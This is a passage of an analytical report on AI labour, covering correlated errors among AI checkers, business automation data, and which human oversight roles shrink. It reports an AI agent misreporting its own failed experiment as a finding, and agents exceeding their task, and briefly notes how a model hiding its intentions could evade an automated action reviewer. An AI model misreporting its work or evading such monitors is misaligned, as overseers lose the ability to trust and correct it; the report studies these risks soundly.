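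The explanation in *Correlated Errors* is that a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have given the same one. Judges also underrate models better than themselves, because they reject right answers to questions they would have got wrong. A cheap checker for an expensive agent may therefore miss errors and also raise many false alarms.

The same paper simulated hiring by twenty firms, each of which used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of those rejected were presumably unsuitable, so shared error does not explain the whole difference, but applying to nineteen more firms helped the others much less than it would have if the rankings had been unrelated.

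Both studies tested models that are now old, mostly on exam questions. Some of the agreement among accurate models may come from faulty answer keys, which can mark two good models wrong for the same right answer. Goel and colleagues nevertheless found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable, so newer models may not be better at checking each other.

### Judging which piece of work is better

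A strategy paper has no right answer to check against, so a reviewer has to judge how good it is. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgement on proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals on which researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points. People agreed with the preferred choice an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and nearly all the others were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

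If eleven judges were each right 60% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right about 75% of the time, nearly as often as people are. Eleven copies of Fable 5 would mostly vote the same way, so their majority would be right little more often than a single copy.

With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about plus or minus ten points. Fable 5 also scored 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each one answered it. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that people had only about ten minutes per proposal, while the model used few tokens and could not search the web. More effort might improve both scores, but newer models have not scored higher. In a November rerun, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below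 chance on TASTE...* (2026), Sarah Wang found that two other new models scored near chance.

Epoch AI has tested models on work its own staff do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task, and that models preferred their own output to better human work. If a copy of a model with that preference checked another copy's work, it could approve a poor draft or undo an employee's improvement.

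In an earlier round reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer produced a simple one. If the model made a cluttered chart because it does not treat clutter as a fault, a copy probably won't flag the clutter either, and it could prefer the chart without recognising it as its own.

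Clear requirements seem to reduce a model's bias toward its own writing. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) tested four models that revised text to follow instructions whose results could be checked, and found that the models had little or no preference for their own writing. An insurer might therefore trust a copy to confirm that a letter gives the claim number, the amount and the deadline for appeal, but not to decide whether the letter will calm an angry customer.

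### Four agents with different facts

Checkers that discuss a case can perform worse than one checker alone. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents discussed decisions such as hiring, investment or buying property, then voted for one of two options. The facts that all four held favoured the wrong option, but individual agents held other facts that should have settled the matter.

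| Who decided | Right choice |
|---|---|
| Four agents running Claude Mythos 5 | About 85% |
| Four agents running one of the other models | 17–36% |
| One agent with all the facts | Nearly 100% |

Anthropic ran 400 decisions for each model. Most groups did worse than tossing a coin, but the experiment was designed so that the shared facts misled them, so the results do not show how often groups fail at ordinary decisions. One agent that had all the facts nearly always chose correctly, which shows that the groups' difficulty was in combining them. Human groups have the same weakness. They tend to discuss what everyone already knows, and a member with a decisive fact may not mention it or may not insist on it.

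At an insurer, four agents might review a flood claim that looks invalid because the customer paid the premium late. Only one has the email in which a manager extended the deadline. If that agent mentions the email once and the other three repeat the payment date, the group may still refuse the claim. The insurer would do better to give one agent the whole file. If the file is too long, each agent could write down its findings before any discussion, and a single objection could be enough to send the claim to a person.

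Azhar and Warren (2026), in *Why one AI is better than four #598*, favour more varied models as a remedy. Their earlier test suggests that variety is not enough. When they blended several models' answers, only about a quarter of the good ideas that only one model had contributed survived. A different model can supply the missing idea, but a consensus procedure may then remove it.

### Making checkers less alike

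A firm can lower the correlation without hiring anyone, most cheaply by giving the work to a fresh instance that has not seen how the first one reached its answer. In Epoch's October tests, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A checker that started from this report might well accept that explanation. A fresh copy given only the settings and the raw results would be more likely to notice the limit, because its context would not contain the wrong conclusion.

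A fresh start removes errors that come from the first instance's context, but not those that come from the model's weights. To catch those, a firm needs a different model or method. *TasteBench* (2026), a test of predicting which foods people find similar, shows how combining two methods can help. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 65.4% of the time and a simple statistical model 61.0%, while a weighted combination reached 68.3%. The gain is small and statistically uncertain, and it depended on how the two were weighted. Plain averaging gave 62.3%, worse than Gemini alone. Goel and colleagues found a similar benefit from differences between models in training. Across 12 pairs of models, a strong model learned more from a weaker one's labels on tasks where the two differed more.

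A model that judges proposals poorly can still be good at finding faults. Theo Browne, an early tester who called GPT-6.2 Astra OpenAI's worst launch ever, still described it as an excellent reviewer that found problems other models had missed, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026). This is one person's impression, but it fits the difference between the tasks. When a reviewer points to a bug, someone can run the program to see whether it fails, but a research proposal can't be tested that quickly.

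The evidence that AI reviewers find real errors in human work, such as the software vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos Preview found, is much stronger. But those results are little help in judging whether an AI catches what another copy missed.

Tests and tools are the most independent checks, because a calculator or a proof checker does not share a language model's blind spots. But if an agent writing insurance payout software misunderstands how the excess works, and a copy writes the tests from the same misunderstanding, the software will pass them all. A person, or at least a different model working from the original policy, should therefore write the expected results.

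### Which faults every copy repeats

Whether a copy is enough to check another copy's work depends mainly on where the error came from. The table shows the likely result of such a check for four kinds of error in an insurance claim.

| Cause of the error | Fresh copy | Another developer's model | Experienced adjuster |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random slip, such as skipping a receipt | Probably catches it | Probably catches it | Probably catches it, unless tired |
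| A tendency in the weights to misread an exclusion | Probably repeats it | May catch it | May catch it |
| A wrong rule in the insurer's instructions | Repeats it | Probably repeats it | Catches it if they know the right rule |
| A telephone promise that is not in the file | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it only if they know or ask |

A fresh copy may well be enough to check a food-spoilage claim, because the likely errors are slips, a program can recalculate the payment, and each loss is small. But if the agents misread a flood exclusion, each copy that checks the result is liable to confirm the error.

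Buying a second model does not help with the last two rows, since both models read the same instructions and the same file. Shared notes can make matters worse. If one agent records a mistaken rule and the firm passes its notes to every other agent, checkers that were independent on that point will all make the same mistake. The insurer could keep its checkers' notes separate, but each checker would then have to learn the correct rules on its own.

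An insurer that depends on copied checkers needs to measure ρ again with old claims after each developer update, because an update can change the agents and their checkers on the same day. People still have to establish which of those old claims were wrong, but they can do that once and use the answers for every copy.

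## Which tasks firms have handed over by late 2026

A firm that can't rely on copies to check each other has reason to start with work that needs little checking. On the volume view, the task should also come up often enough to repay the cost of setting it up. The evidence on parallel agents suggests starting with work that splits into separate cases, and paying for many agents at once only where waiting is expensive. Answering billing questions meets all these criteria. Estimating the final cost of injury claims meets only some of them, because an insurer may have thousands of separate claims but can't check the estimates for years.

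The predictions overlap so much that the most useful cases are those where they differ. Programmers seldom do exactly the same task twice, so a firm counting its own repetitions would automate programming late. But automatic tests can check much of the work within minutes, which favours automating it early. Firms did automate programming early. In *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, a survey by Anthropic, which sells coding agents, 86% of organisations were using such agents for production code. This still fits the volume view if the vendor's volume is what matters, since one coding agent serves programmers at thousands of firms.

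### What businesses automate through programming interfaces

Businesses usually automate a task by connecting their software to a model through an application programming interface, or API. The software can then send ten thousand requests as easily as one, without anyone typing. Anthropic samples this traffic for its Economic Index, a recurring study that sorts anonymised use of Claude by the tasks in the O*NET database. Anthropic counts a conversation as automated if the user hands over the task and does little more than send back corrections, and as augmented if the user works through the task with Claude, learns from it or has it check something. In September 2025, it classed 77% of business API use as automated, compared with about half of the use of its chat service, Claude.ai.

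For the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) examined a week in February. The ten most common tasks made up 33% of API traffic, up from 28% the previous August. On Claude.ai, the share of the top ten fell from 24% in November to 19%. One-time setup work would explain the difference. A person can try a new task in a chat window by typing a request, while a business using the API has to build something first, so it chooses tasks it will repeat. The pattern is only suggestive, because a few large customers could also account for much of the API traffic.

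Customer service, including help with payments and billing, is common in the API data. Two other kinds of work, sales and investing, at least doubled their share between November and February. In sales, firms use Claude to research possible business customers, fill gaps in customer records and draft first emails. In investing, they use it to monitor markets, propose investments and keep traders informed. The table compares these tasks and programming with the four predictions.

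| Work | Repeats often | Splits into separate cases | Cheap to check | Speed worth extra compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing questions | Yes | Yes | Partly, from the account | Yes, while the customer waits |
| First emails to possible customers | Yes | Yes | Partly, from the replies | Seldom |
| Market monitoring | Yes | Mostly | The facts, but not the advice | Yes |
| Programming | Each job differs | Partly | Often, with tests | Sometimes |

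Sales emails suggest that firms will hand over a task that is hard to check if mistakes do little harm. A clumsy email may only lose a potential customer. Investment proposals may not be an exception, even though a bad one can lose a lot of money and take months to show. The category also includes simple monitoring, and Anthropic's figures don't show how many firms act on a proposal before a person has read it.

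The March edition also found that the automated share of API traffic had fallen sharply since November. PPC Land, a marketing news site, attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had come to make up much of the traffic, and it splits one coding job into many small requests, which Anthropic labels as separate tasks. A job that a programmer had handed over completely could therefore appear as a series of revisions and checks. This explanation is plausible, but even if it is right, the 77% figure is out of date.

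API data doesn't record what happens after the model replies. At Allianz, requests to the coverage agent would probably count as automated, although a claims professional still decides whether to pay. The sample covers only traffic sent directly to Anthropic, so it leaves out businesses that reach Claude through another company's service.

### How much people delegate

In chat, the balance between delegation and collaboration has changed little. According to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), the share of Claude.ai use that was collaborative ("augmented") fell from 57% in January 2025 to 52% in November 2025. PPC Land reports 53% for February 2026. Models improved greatly over those thirteen months, so better models alone don't seem to make people hand over more work in chat.

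The product they use appears to matter more. In its June edition, Anthropic (2026) compared Claude Code with Claude's chat service and Cowork, an agent for office work. Ratings of how much Claude decided for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5, averaged 0.37 points higher in Claude Code. About two thirds of the gap came from people delegating more of the same kind of work. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in chat or Cowork and one request in Claude Code.

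Claude Code users also chose more capable models. They used Opus in 54% of their sessions, compared with 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. When Anthropic compared only conversations on the less capable Sonnet, a gap of 0.26 points remained. Some of that gap may reflect who uses Claude Code, since people who want to delegate have a reason to choose it.

Autonomy on this scale reflects how many choices Claude makes, not how much of the task a user delegates. Translation scores low even when a user leaves all of it to Claude, because the original text determines most of the choices. Apps, games and presentations score high because they leave many choices to Claude, and they also tend to use more compute.

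The cost of running AI on a task does not closely follow the wages of the people who usually do it. Marketing managers earn roughly twice as much per hour as editors, and the work they typically do used about 2.5 times as many tokens. But pharmacists earn roughly three times as much as statistical assistants, and their tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens. Automating pharmacists' tasks would therefore save far more per token. If a pharmacy keeps its pharmacists, the reasons are more likely to be the consequences of a mistake, the law and the parts of the job that happen at the counter than the cost of running AI.

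*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that about 56% of work-related messages asked OpenAI's chatbot to produce something, most often writing. The messages came from consumer accounts and were sent before the rise of agents. Even among users of OpenAI's Codex agent, few run several agents at once, so most people still make little use of copying.

Briefly's *Anthropic studied its own engineers to see how AI is changing work* describes an August 2025 study that drew on a survey of 132 Anthropic engineers and 53 interviews. The engineers said they could fully delegate between 0 and 20% of their work, mainly tasks that were boring or easy to verify. They also said 27% of the work they did with Claude, including nice-to-have dashboards, would not have been done otherwise. This is some of the best evidence that cheap AI labour leads firms to take on tasks too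 small to hire someone for.

A year later, interactive agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Many built tools to monitor the agents instead. Employees can't be reading all of this output closely, whatever share of their work they would now describe as fully delegated.

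Programmers make up a much larger share of these samples than of most firms' staff. Roughly 30% of the 9,700 or so regular Claude users surveyed for Anthropic's June edition worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers. Only 12% of respondents were women. First-year workers' estimates of the share of their tasks that AI could already do were about 10 percentage points higher than those of workers with at least 15 years of experience. When asked what AI would never do, respondents mostly named work that needs judgement or knowledge of the situation, which fits the difficulty of giving copies knowledge that nobody has written down.

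### What AI can do on paid projects

Usage data show which tasks people try with AI, but measuring how often it succeeds requires tests. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, product design and data analysis. Each project included the client's brief, the files needed for the work and the result a professional had delivered. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's result as at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

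In October 2025 the best agent passed 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* gave a rate of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The rise in agents' success rate changes whether it is worth trying an agent first. The average project took a professional 29 hours and cost $633, or about $22 an hour. Suppose a client has 100 such projects, spends an hour at the same rate checking each agent's attempt, and hires a person whenever the agent fails. The checks cost $2,200. If the projects that succeed are as expensive as the rest, a 2.5% success rate saves the client about $1,600 in fees, which is less than the cost of the checks. A 41.3% success rate saves about $26,000 in fees, or about $24,000 after paying for the checks but before paying for compute.

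Checking may take longer outside the test, because the evaluators had a professional's finished work to compare with, which a client would not have. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed checklists but found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards, so they had people judge the work as a whole.

The index also leaves out projects that require physical work, dealing with people, or waiting to see whether the work succeeded, such as raising a website's position in search results. The brief is complete from the start, so the agent never has to ask what the client wants. Liu and colleagues found that models miss many of the requirements when they have to ask for them. A success rate of 41.3% on these projects therefore does not mean that AI can do 41.3% of remote jobs.

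METR measures something narrower, the length of task that a model can complete in half of its attempts. It times skilled people on each task, then estimates how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts this time horizon at up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. Time horizons are now doubling every 3.6 months, a pace that would raise them tenfold in a year.

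METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its task times are for someone with little or no background in the project, such as a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who already knows the company's software might finish a 27-hour task much sooner. The tasks are self-contained and come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

Running several copies of a model on the same task can make up for a 50% success rate if a test can pick out the good attempts. If the attempts were independent, four of them would include at least one success about 94% of the time. But copies of one model are not independent. A 50% success rate could mean that the model nearly always completes half the tasks and never completes the others, in which case extra attempts would add almost nothing.

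Models remain weaker at work that a computer can't check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. The article attributes the difference to reinforcement learning, which developers can use most easily where a computer can check the answer. Work that is easy to check is therefore also work that models do well, so a firm may automate it for either reason.

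### Three kinds of work compared

The evidence of AI use is strongest in software, but AI has had a much smaller effect on finished products than on code. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

This gap could arise because some steps have to wait for others to finish. Suppose writing code took 36% of the time needed for a release, and AI made it 2.8 times as fast. If everything else took as long as before, a release would take 77% of its former time, and a team could make 30% more releases. Even with unlimited coding agents, the gain would be at most 56%, because agreeing what to build, testing it and getting approval would still take 64% of the original time. The calculation is only an illustration, since part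 of the extra activity may have been small changes that nobody needed to release.

In customer support, each conversation is mostly separate, many questions recur and customers dislike waiting. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) ranks occupations by "observed exposure", which combines what models could do with what people already use Claude for, and gives automated use more weight. xskill's Russian summary of the paper lists customer service representatives among the most exposed, along with programmers (75%) and data entry workers (67%).

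The handover of such work can seem complete too early, as it did at the Swedish payments company Klarna. In February 2024 Klarna announced that an AI assistant had handled two thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It said customers were getting their problems solved in under two minutes instead of eleven. But in May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

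Klarna kept the assistant and gave only part of the work back to people. The case supports the view that people will handle exceptions, but Klarna saw the need for them only after it had stopped hiring them. A firm can measure the length of a chat immediately, while a customer who gives up in frustration may look the same in the records as one whose problem is solved.

Payroll data suggest that the change in support work has mostly affected younger staff. An analysis from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research covers customer service representatives at firms that use the payroll company ADP. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, employment of young representatives weakened, while employment of older ones held steady or grew. The data cover the same firms for five years, so a change in the sample can't be the cause, but they don't show which firms used AI.

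Document checks can be easier to hand over completely if the firm has already written down what it will approve. Each document is a separate case, and the firm can test the agent on documents that people have already approved or rejected. Neely (2026), in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, describes a company that deployed an agent to check documents against its approval rules and then cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. That figure refers to planned hires, so it does not mean that the agent replaced 90% of the existing reviewers.

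Another company decided it could do without junior analysts because its executives could now use AI to query its databases themselves. The saving came from removing the hand-off between the person with the question and the person who knew the query language, not from automating a large volume of identical work. It depends on executives noticing when an answer is wrong, and Neely points out that junior analysts used to learn that skill by writing and defending such queries.

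### Less hiring and few layoffs

Both examples come from Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), a study of 58 companies that use Claude. Two thirds said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two companies described eliminating a position that someone held. Most of the companies hiring less expected to grow without adding the staff they would once have needed. About a third of the reductions came from not replacing people who resigned.

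Cuts to outside workers can be even harder to see. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, reports that contractors, especially those abroad, were feeling the effects first. Their lost work would not be counted as layoffs by the client, and if they live outside the United States, it would not appear in American employment figures either.

Anthropic chose the companies for variety, so the shares don't represent business as a whole, and a supplier's customers may judge its product more favorably than other firms would. But the finance chief of the software company ServiceNow told investors something similar in October, in a remark quoted by Neely: "we're able to not hire as many people". Anthropic itself has been hiring for a smaller share of junior technical positions, according to Wilmers and colleagues.

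With an elastic supply of AI labour, a growing firm could handle more work without hiring more people. Suppose an insurer has 100 adjusters and its claims increase by 10%. It would once have hired ten more adjusters. If it runs more AI instances instead, all 100 adjusters keep their jobs, but the ten people it would have hired have to look for work elsewhere.

Representative surveys find smaller effects so far. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of firms used AI, yet more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years. They answered before the models of late 2026 existed, so their forecasts are less reliable than their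 reports about the past.

Estimates of the share of firms using AI depend heavily on the survey question. The US Census Bureau asked businesses whether, in the past two weeks, they had used AI to produce goods or services. From the answers, The Economist estimated in late 2025 that the share, weighted by employment, was 11% and had recently fallen. A firm where a manager drafts emails with a chatbot could truthfully answer no to the bureau's question but yes to a broader one about AI use.

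Unemployment has not clearly risen. TechInformed reports that Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic increase among workers in the most exposed occupations since ChatGPT's release, but did find tentative signs of slower hiring at ages 22 to 25. In July 2026, McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment. Fortune (2026) contrasts this with a May 2025 warning from Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Nothing like that had happened by July 2026, although most of the five years remained. Slower hiring may also take longer than layoffs to show up in unemployment figures, since a graduate who can't find office work may take another job or stay in education.

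### More copies or better models

The clearest gains in ability have come from better models, and presumably also from better software around them. The Remote Labor Index judges one finished piece of work per project, so a firm could not have raised its agents' score from 2.5% to 41.3% just by running the 2025 agents more often. The same is true of METR's time horizons, apart from any gain from helpers an agent runs during a task.

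Once an AI agent can settle an insurance claim, the insurer can use copies of it to settle ten thousand, but if the agent fails at the task, copying only multiplies the failures. Copying should therefore have the largest effects on tasks that firms have in great numbers and that a model has recently become good enough to do. Each improvement in a model's ability can then look like a sudden rise in the use of copies.

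Employment data can't distinguish AI that helps workers do a task faster from AI copies that do the task on their own. Suppose an insurer settles a fifth more claims per adjuster. Each adjuster may be working faster with an AI assistant, or copies may be settling a sixth of the claims on their own. The insurer needs fewer new adjusters in both cases. The two cases would differ in the week after a storm, when assisted adjusters would still have to work overtime and copies would not, but annual headcount surveys don't capture that difference.

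Wilmers and colleagues followed individual employees at Anthropic and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Because the study tracked the same people over time, differences in talent between early adopters and others don't explain the rise. But the models improved during the same months that staff began running more agents, so the rise includes the effects of both.

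## Which oversight roles disappear first

Handling Allianz's food-spoilage claims involves several oversight roles: a claims professional decides on payments, a colleague rereads large claims, a team leader assigns them, and a lawyer signs the defence when a customer sues. Running more agents adds work to all of these roles, but far more to some than to others. An AI instance can also take over some of them much more easily than others.

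| Role | What thousands of instances do to its workload | Can an AI instance do it? | What keeps a person there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each step | Grows with every action, so fastest of all | Mostly | Actions that are hard to undo |
| Reading a case a second time | Grows with the number of cases | Yes, if its errors differ from the first reader's | Errors that AI readers share |
| Inspecting a sample | Hardly grows, if the aim is to measure an error rate | Yes, and it can inspect every case | The AI inspector needs checking too |
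| Reviewing finished work | Grows with output | Partly | Requirements that nobody wrote down |
| Supervising and coordinating a team | Grows with the number of workers and hand-offs | Often, if the team consists of agents | Disputes and priorities among people |
| Signing off with legal responsibility | Grows with the number of documents to sign | No, because it has no licence and no assets | The law, and customers who want someone to hold liable |

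### Approving each step

Until 2026, coding agents normally stopped to ask the user before running a command that could affect anything outside their workspace. Suppose an agent asks twenty times an hour and the user needs five seconds for each answer. One agent takes less than two minutes of the user's time an hour, but a thousand agents would need about 28 people answering full time.

Most users had stopped reading the requests long before then. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of them. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off, and about half of command-line users had written rules that approved some commands automatically. The high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands were probably harmless. To test how closely people read the requests, Anthropic had 1,053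 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

The testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. An automated check, in which a separate model judges each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught fewer as a session went on, falling from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after fifty or more requests.

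Keeping the person as a second check would have added almost nothing. The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, which would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The true gap between the two checks may be smaller, because the testers had less to lose than employees working on their own company's systems, and Anthropic sells the product that did better. But the gap would have to be far smaller to justify the 28 people.

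In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans, and in late October it began extending the change to most Claude apps. OpenAI had already released something similar for its Codex agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a typical set of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. The sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can do little damage, contained 9,280 of them. A reviewing agent approved 713 of the remaining 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the coding agent found a safer way to continue, so the user had to handle three requests instead of 720.

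The reviewing agent makes mistakes too. In tests with invented cases, it stopped about 90% of the actions in which an agent went too far in pursuit of its task. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it doesn't guarantee security, and that a model hiding its intentions could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't look.

People still approve some steps themselves when a mistake would be hard to undo. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, interviewed engineers at three companies that use Anthropic's automated check. One goes back to checking each action by hand when an agent works on systems that serve customers. Two others don't let an agent send anything to a colleague without their approval.

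Users also review plans much more carefully than commands, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of its individual requests. A plan depends on what the user wants, which the user knows better than the agent does, while the danger of a command is mostly visible in its text. One plan can also cover hundreds of commands, so approving plans takes far fewer decisions. Approval therefore seems to be moving from individual steps to plans.

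### Reading a case a second time

Breast-screening programmes in several European countries have two radiologists read every mammogram. A Swedish trial tested whether AI could make most of the second readings unnecessary. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson et al., 2026), published in *The Lancet*, reports the final results.

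Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. The AI scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, collects the figures from the trial's separate publications.

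| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, from two readings per woman to about 1.1. Their cancer detection rate and the share of cancers they found both rose by a statistically significant amount, without more false alarms.

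The difference in interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next, was not statistically significant. These cancers matter because screening missed some of them. There were roughly 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference of 12%. With numbers this small, the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial therefore supports the claim it was designed to test, that AI-supported reading is not meaningfully worse, but AusDoc claims more in its headline. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers detected would never have caused harm.

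Most of these cases no longer had a second reader, but a radiologist still read every mammogram. This pairs a person with a machine, and their mistakes probably overlap less than those of two copies of one model would. It therefore gives little support to an insurer that wants one AI instance to assess a claim and another to check it. Some medical tests can also do without the first reader. Sánchez cites a trial in which an AI system screened 900 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes, with no specialist looking at the images. It correctly cleared 91% of those without the disease but missed about one in eight of those who had it.

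The remaining reader may also become less independent. In one experiment that Sánchez reviews, radiologists' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were wrong. In another study, doctors' detection rate for growths in colonoscopies done without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had got used to working with it, although a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. If a hospital drops the second radiologist because a human still reads every scan, it is relying on that human to disagree with the AI when the AI is wrong.

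Reducing the number of readings does not necessarily reduce the number of radiologists. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, the researchers see the strongest case for AI in programmes that are short of staff, where the time saved would shorten waiting lists. An insurer that already has enough adjusters would be more likely to stop paying for the second reading and hire fewer adjusters.

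### Inspecting a sample

Call centres have long employed people to listen to a small share of calls and score how well staff handled them. AI can transcribe and score every call. Suppose an insurer takes 100,000 calls a month, and in 100 of them staff promise a customer cover that the policy doesn't include. An inspector who listens to a random 2,000 calls can expect to find two of those promises. If an AI inspector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other calls, people who check the flagged calls will find 80 bad promises in about 1,080 calls, which is forty times as many for roughly half the work.

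Social media companies have gone further because they have far more to inspect. In August 2025 TikTok put hundreds of British moderators' jobs at risk as it moved more of the work to AI and to other offices. It told the BBC that automated systems already made 85% of its removals. That figure doesn't measure how many harmful posts the systems miss or how many harmless ones they remove.

To answer those questions, a firm needs a different kind of inspection that measures how good the AI is. The inspectors must not have seen the AI's verdict, but the firm doesn't need many of them. To estimate an error rate of about 5% to within one percentage point, they have to check roughly 1,800 randomly chosen calls, whether the firm handles 100,000 or ten million. At ten minutes a call, that takes 300 hours. A firm that multiplies its AI agents by a hundred can therefore keep the same small team if it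 wants only one overall error rate. If it wants a separate rate for each language, product or type of customer, it needs a sample for each.

Employees who listen to calls to find bad ones are much more at risk of being replaced by AI than those who check how accurately the AI finds them. In many firms the same people do both jobs, and a manager who sees that AI now scores every call may conclude that nobody needs to listen to any.

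### Reviewing finished work

At most software companies, a programmer who wants to change the code submits a pull request, which a colleague reads before the change becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI within a year. By April 2026, the average developer was submitting 2.1 times as many pull requests as before.

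Because the company had also grown, the total number of pull requests was 3.1 times as high, but the number of human reviewers had grown only by half. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%.

Because these shares alone make it look as though human review was disappearing, the next table applies them to the growth in volume. It shows how the amount of human work changed for every 100 pull requests at the start.

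| | Before the goal | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before and approved nearly three times as many without comment. The company kept the reviewer role and did not cut the number of reviewers, but it let most of the additional pull requests through either unread or with an approval that may have taken seconds.

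The quality measures do not show that this did any harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat these measures as rough indicators because they miss unnoticed faults and code that will be hard to maintain. A reviewer can also read a change carefully and approve it without comment. Pull requests written with AI took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance, which could mean that reviewers were thorough or that the requests were waiting in a queue.

 

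Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, among changes to public AI research code with no sign of AI use, the share formally reviewed by someone other than the author stayed at about 80%. For contributors the paper calls fleet operators, apparently those who run many agents at once, the share fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. These contributors already had less of their work reviewed before agents arrived, so habit explains part of the gap between the two groups but doesn't explain the decline.

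Software companies disagree about whether people should still review code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes StrongDM's instructions to its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Other developers insist that a person must remain accountable at every step. OpenAI has a model review every internal pull request, though people may read them too.

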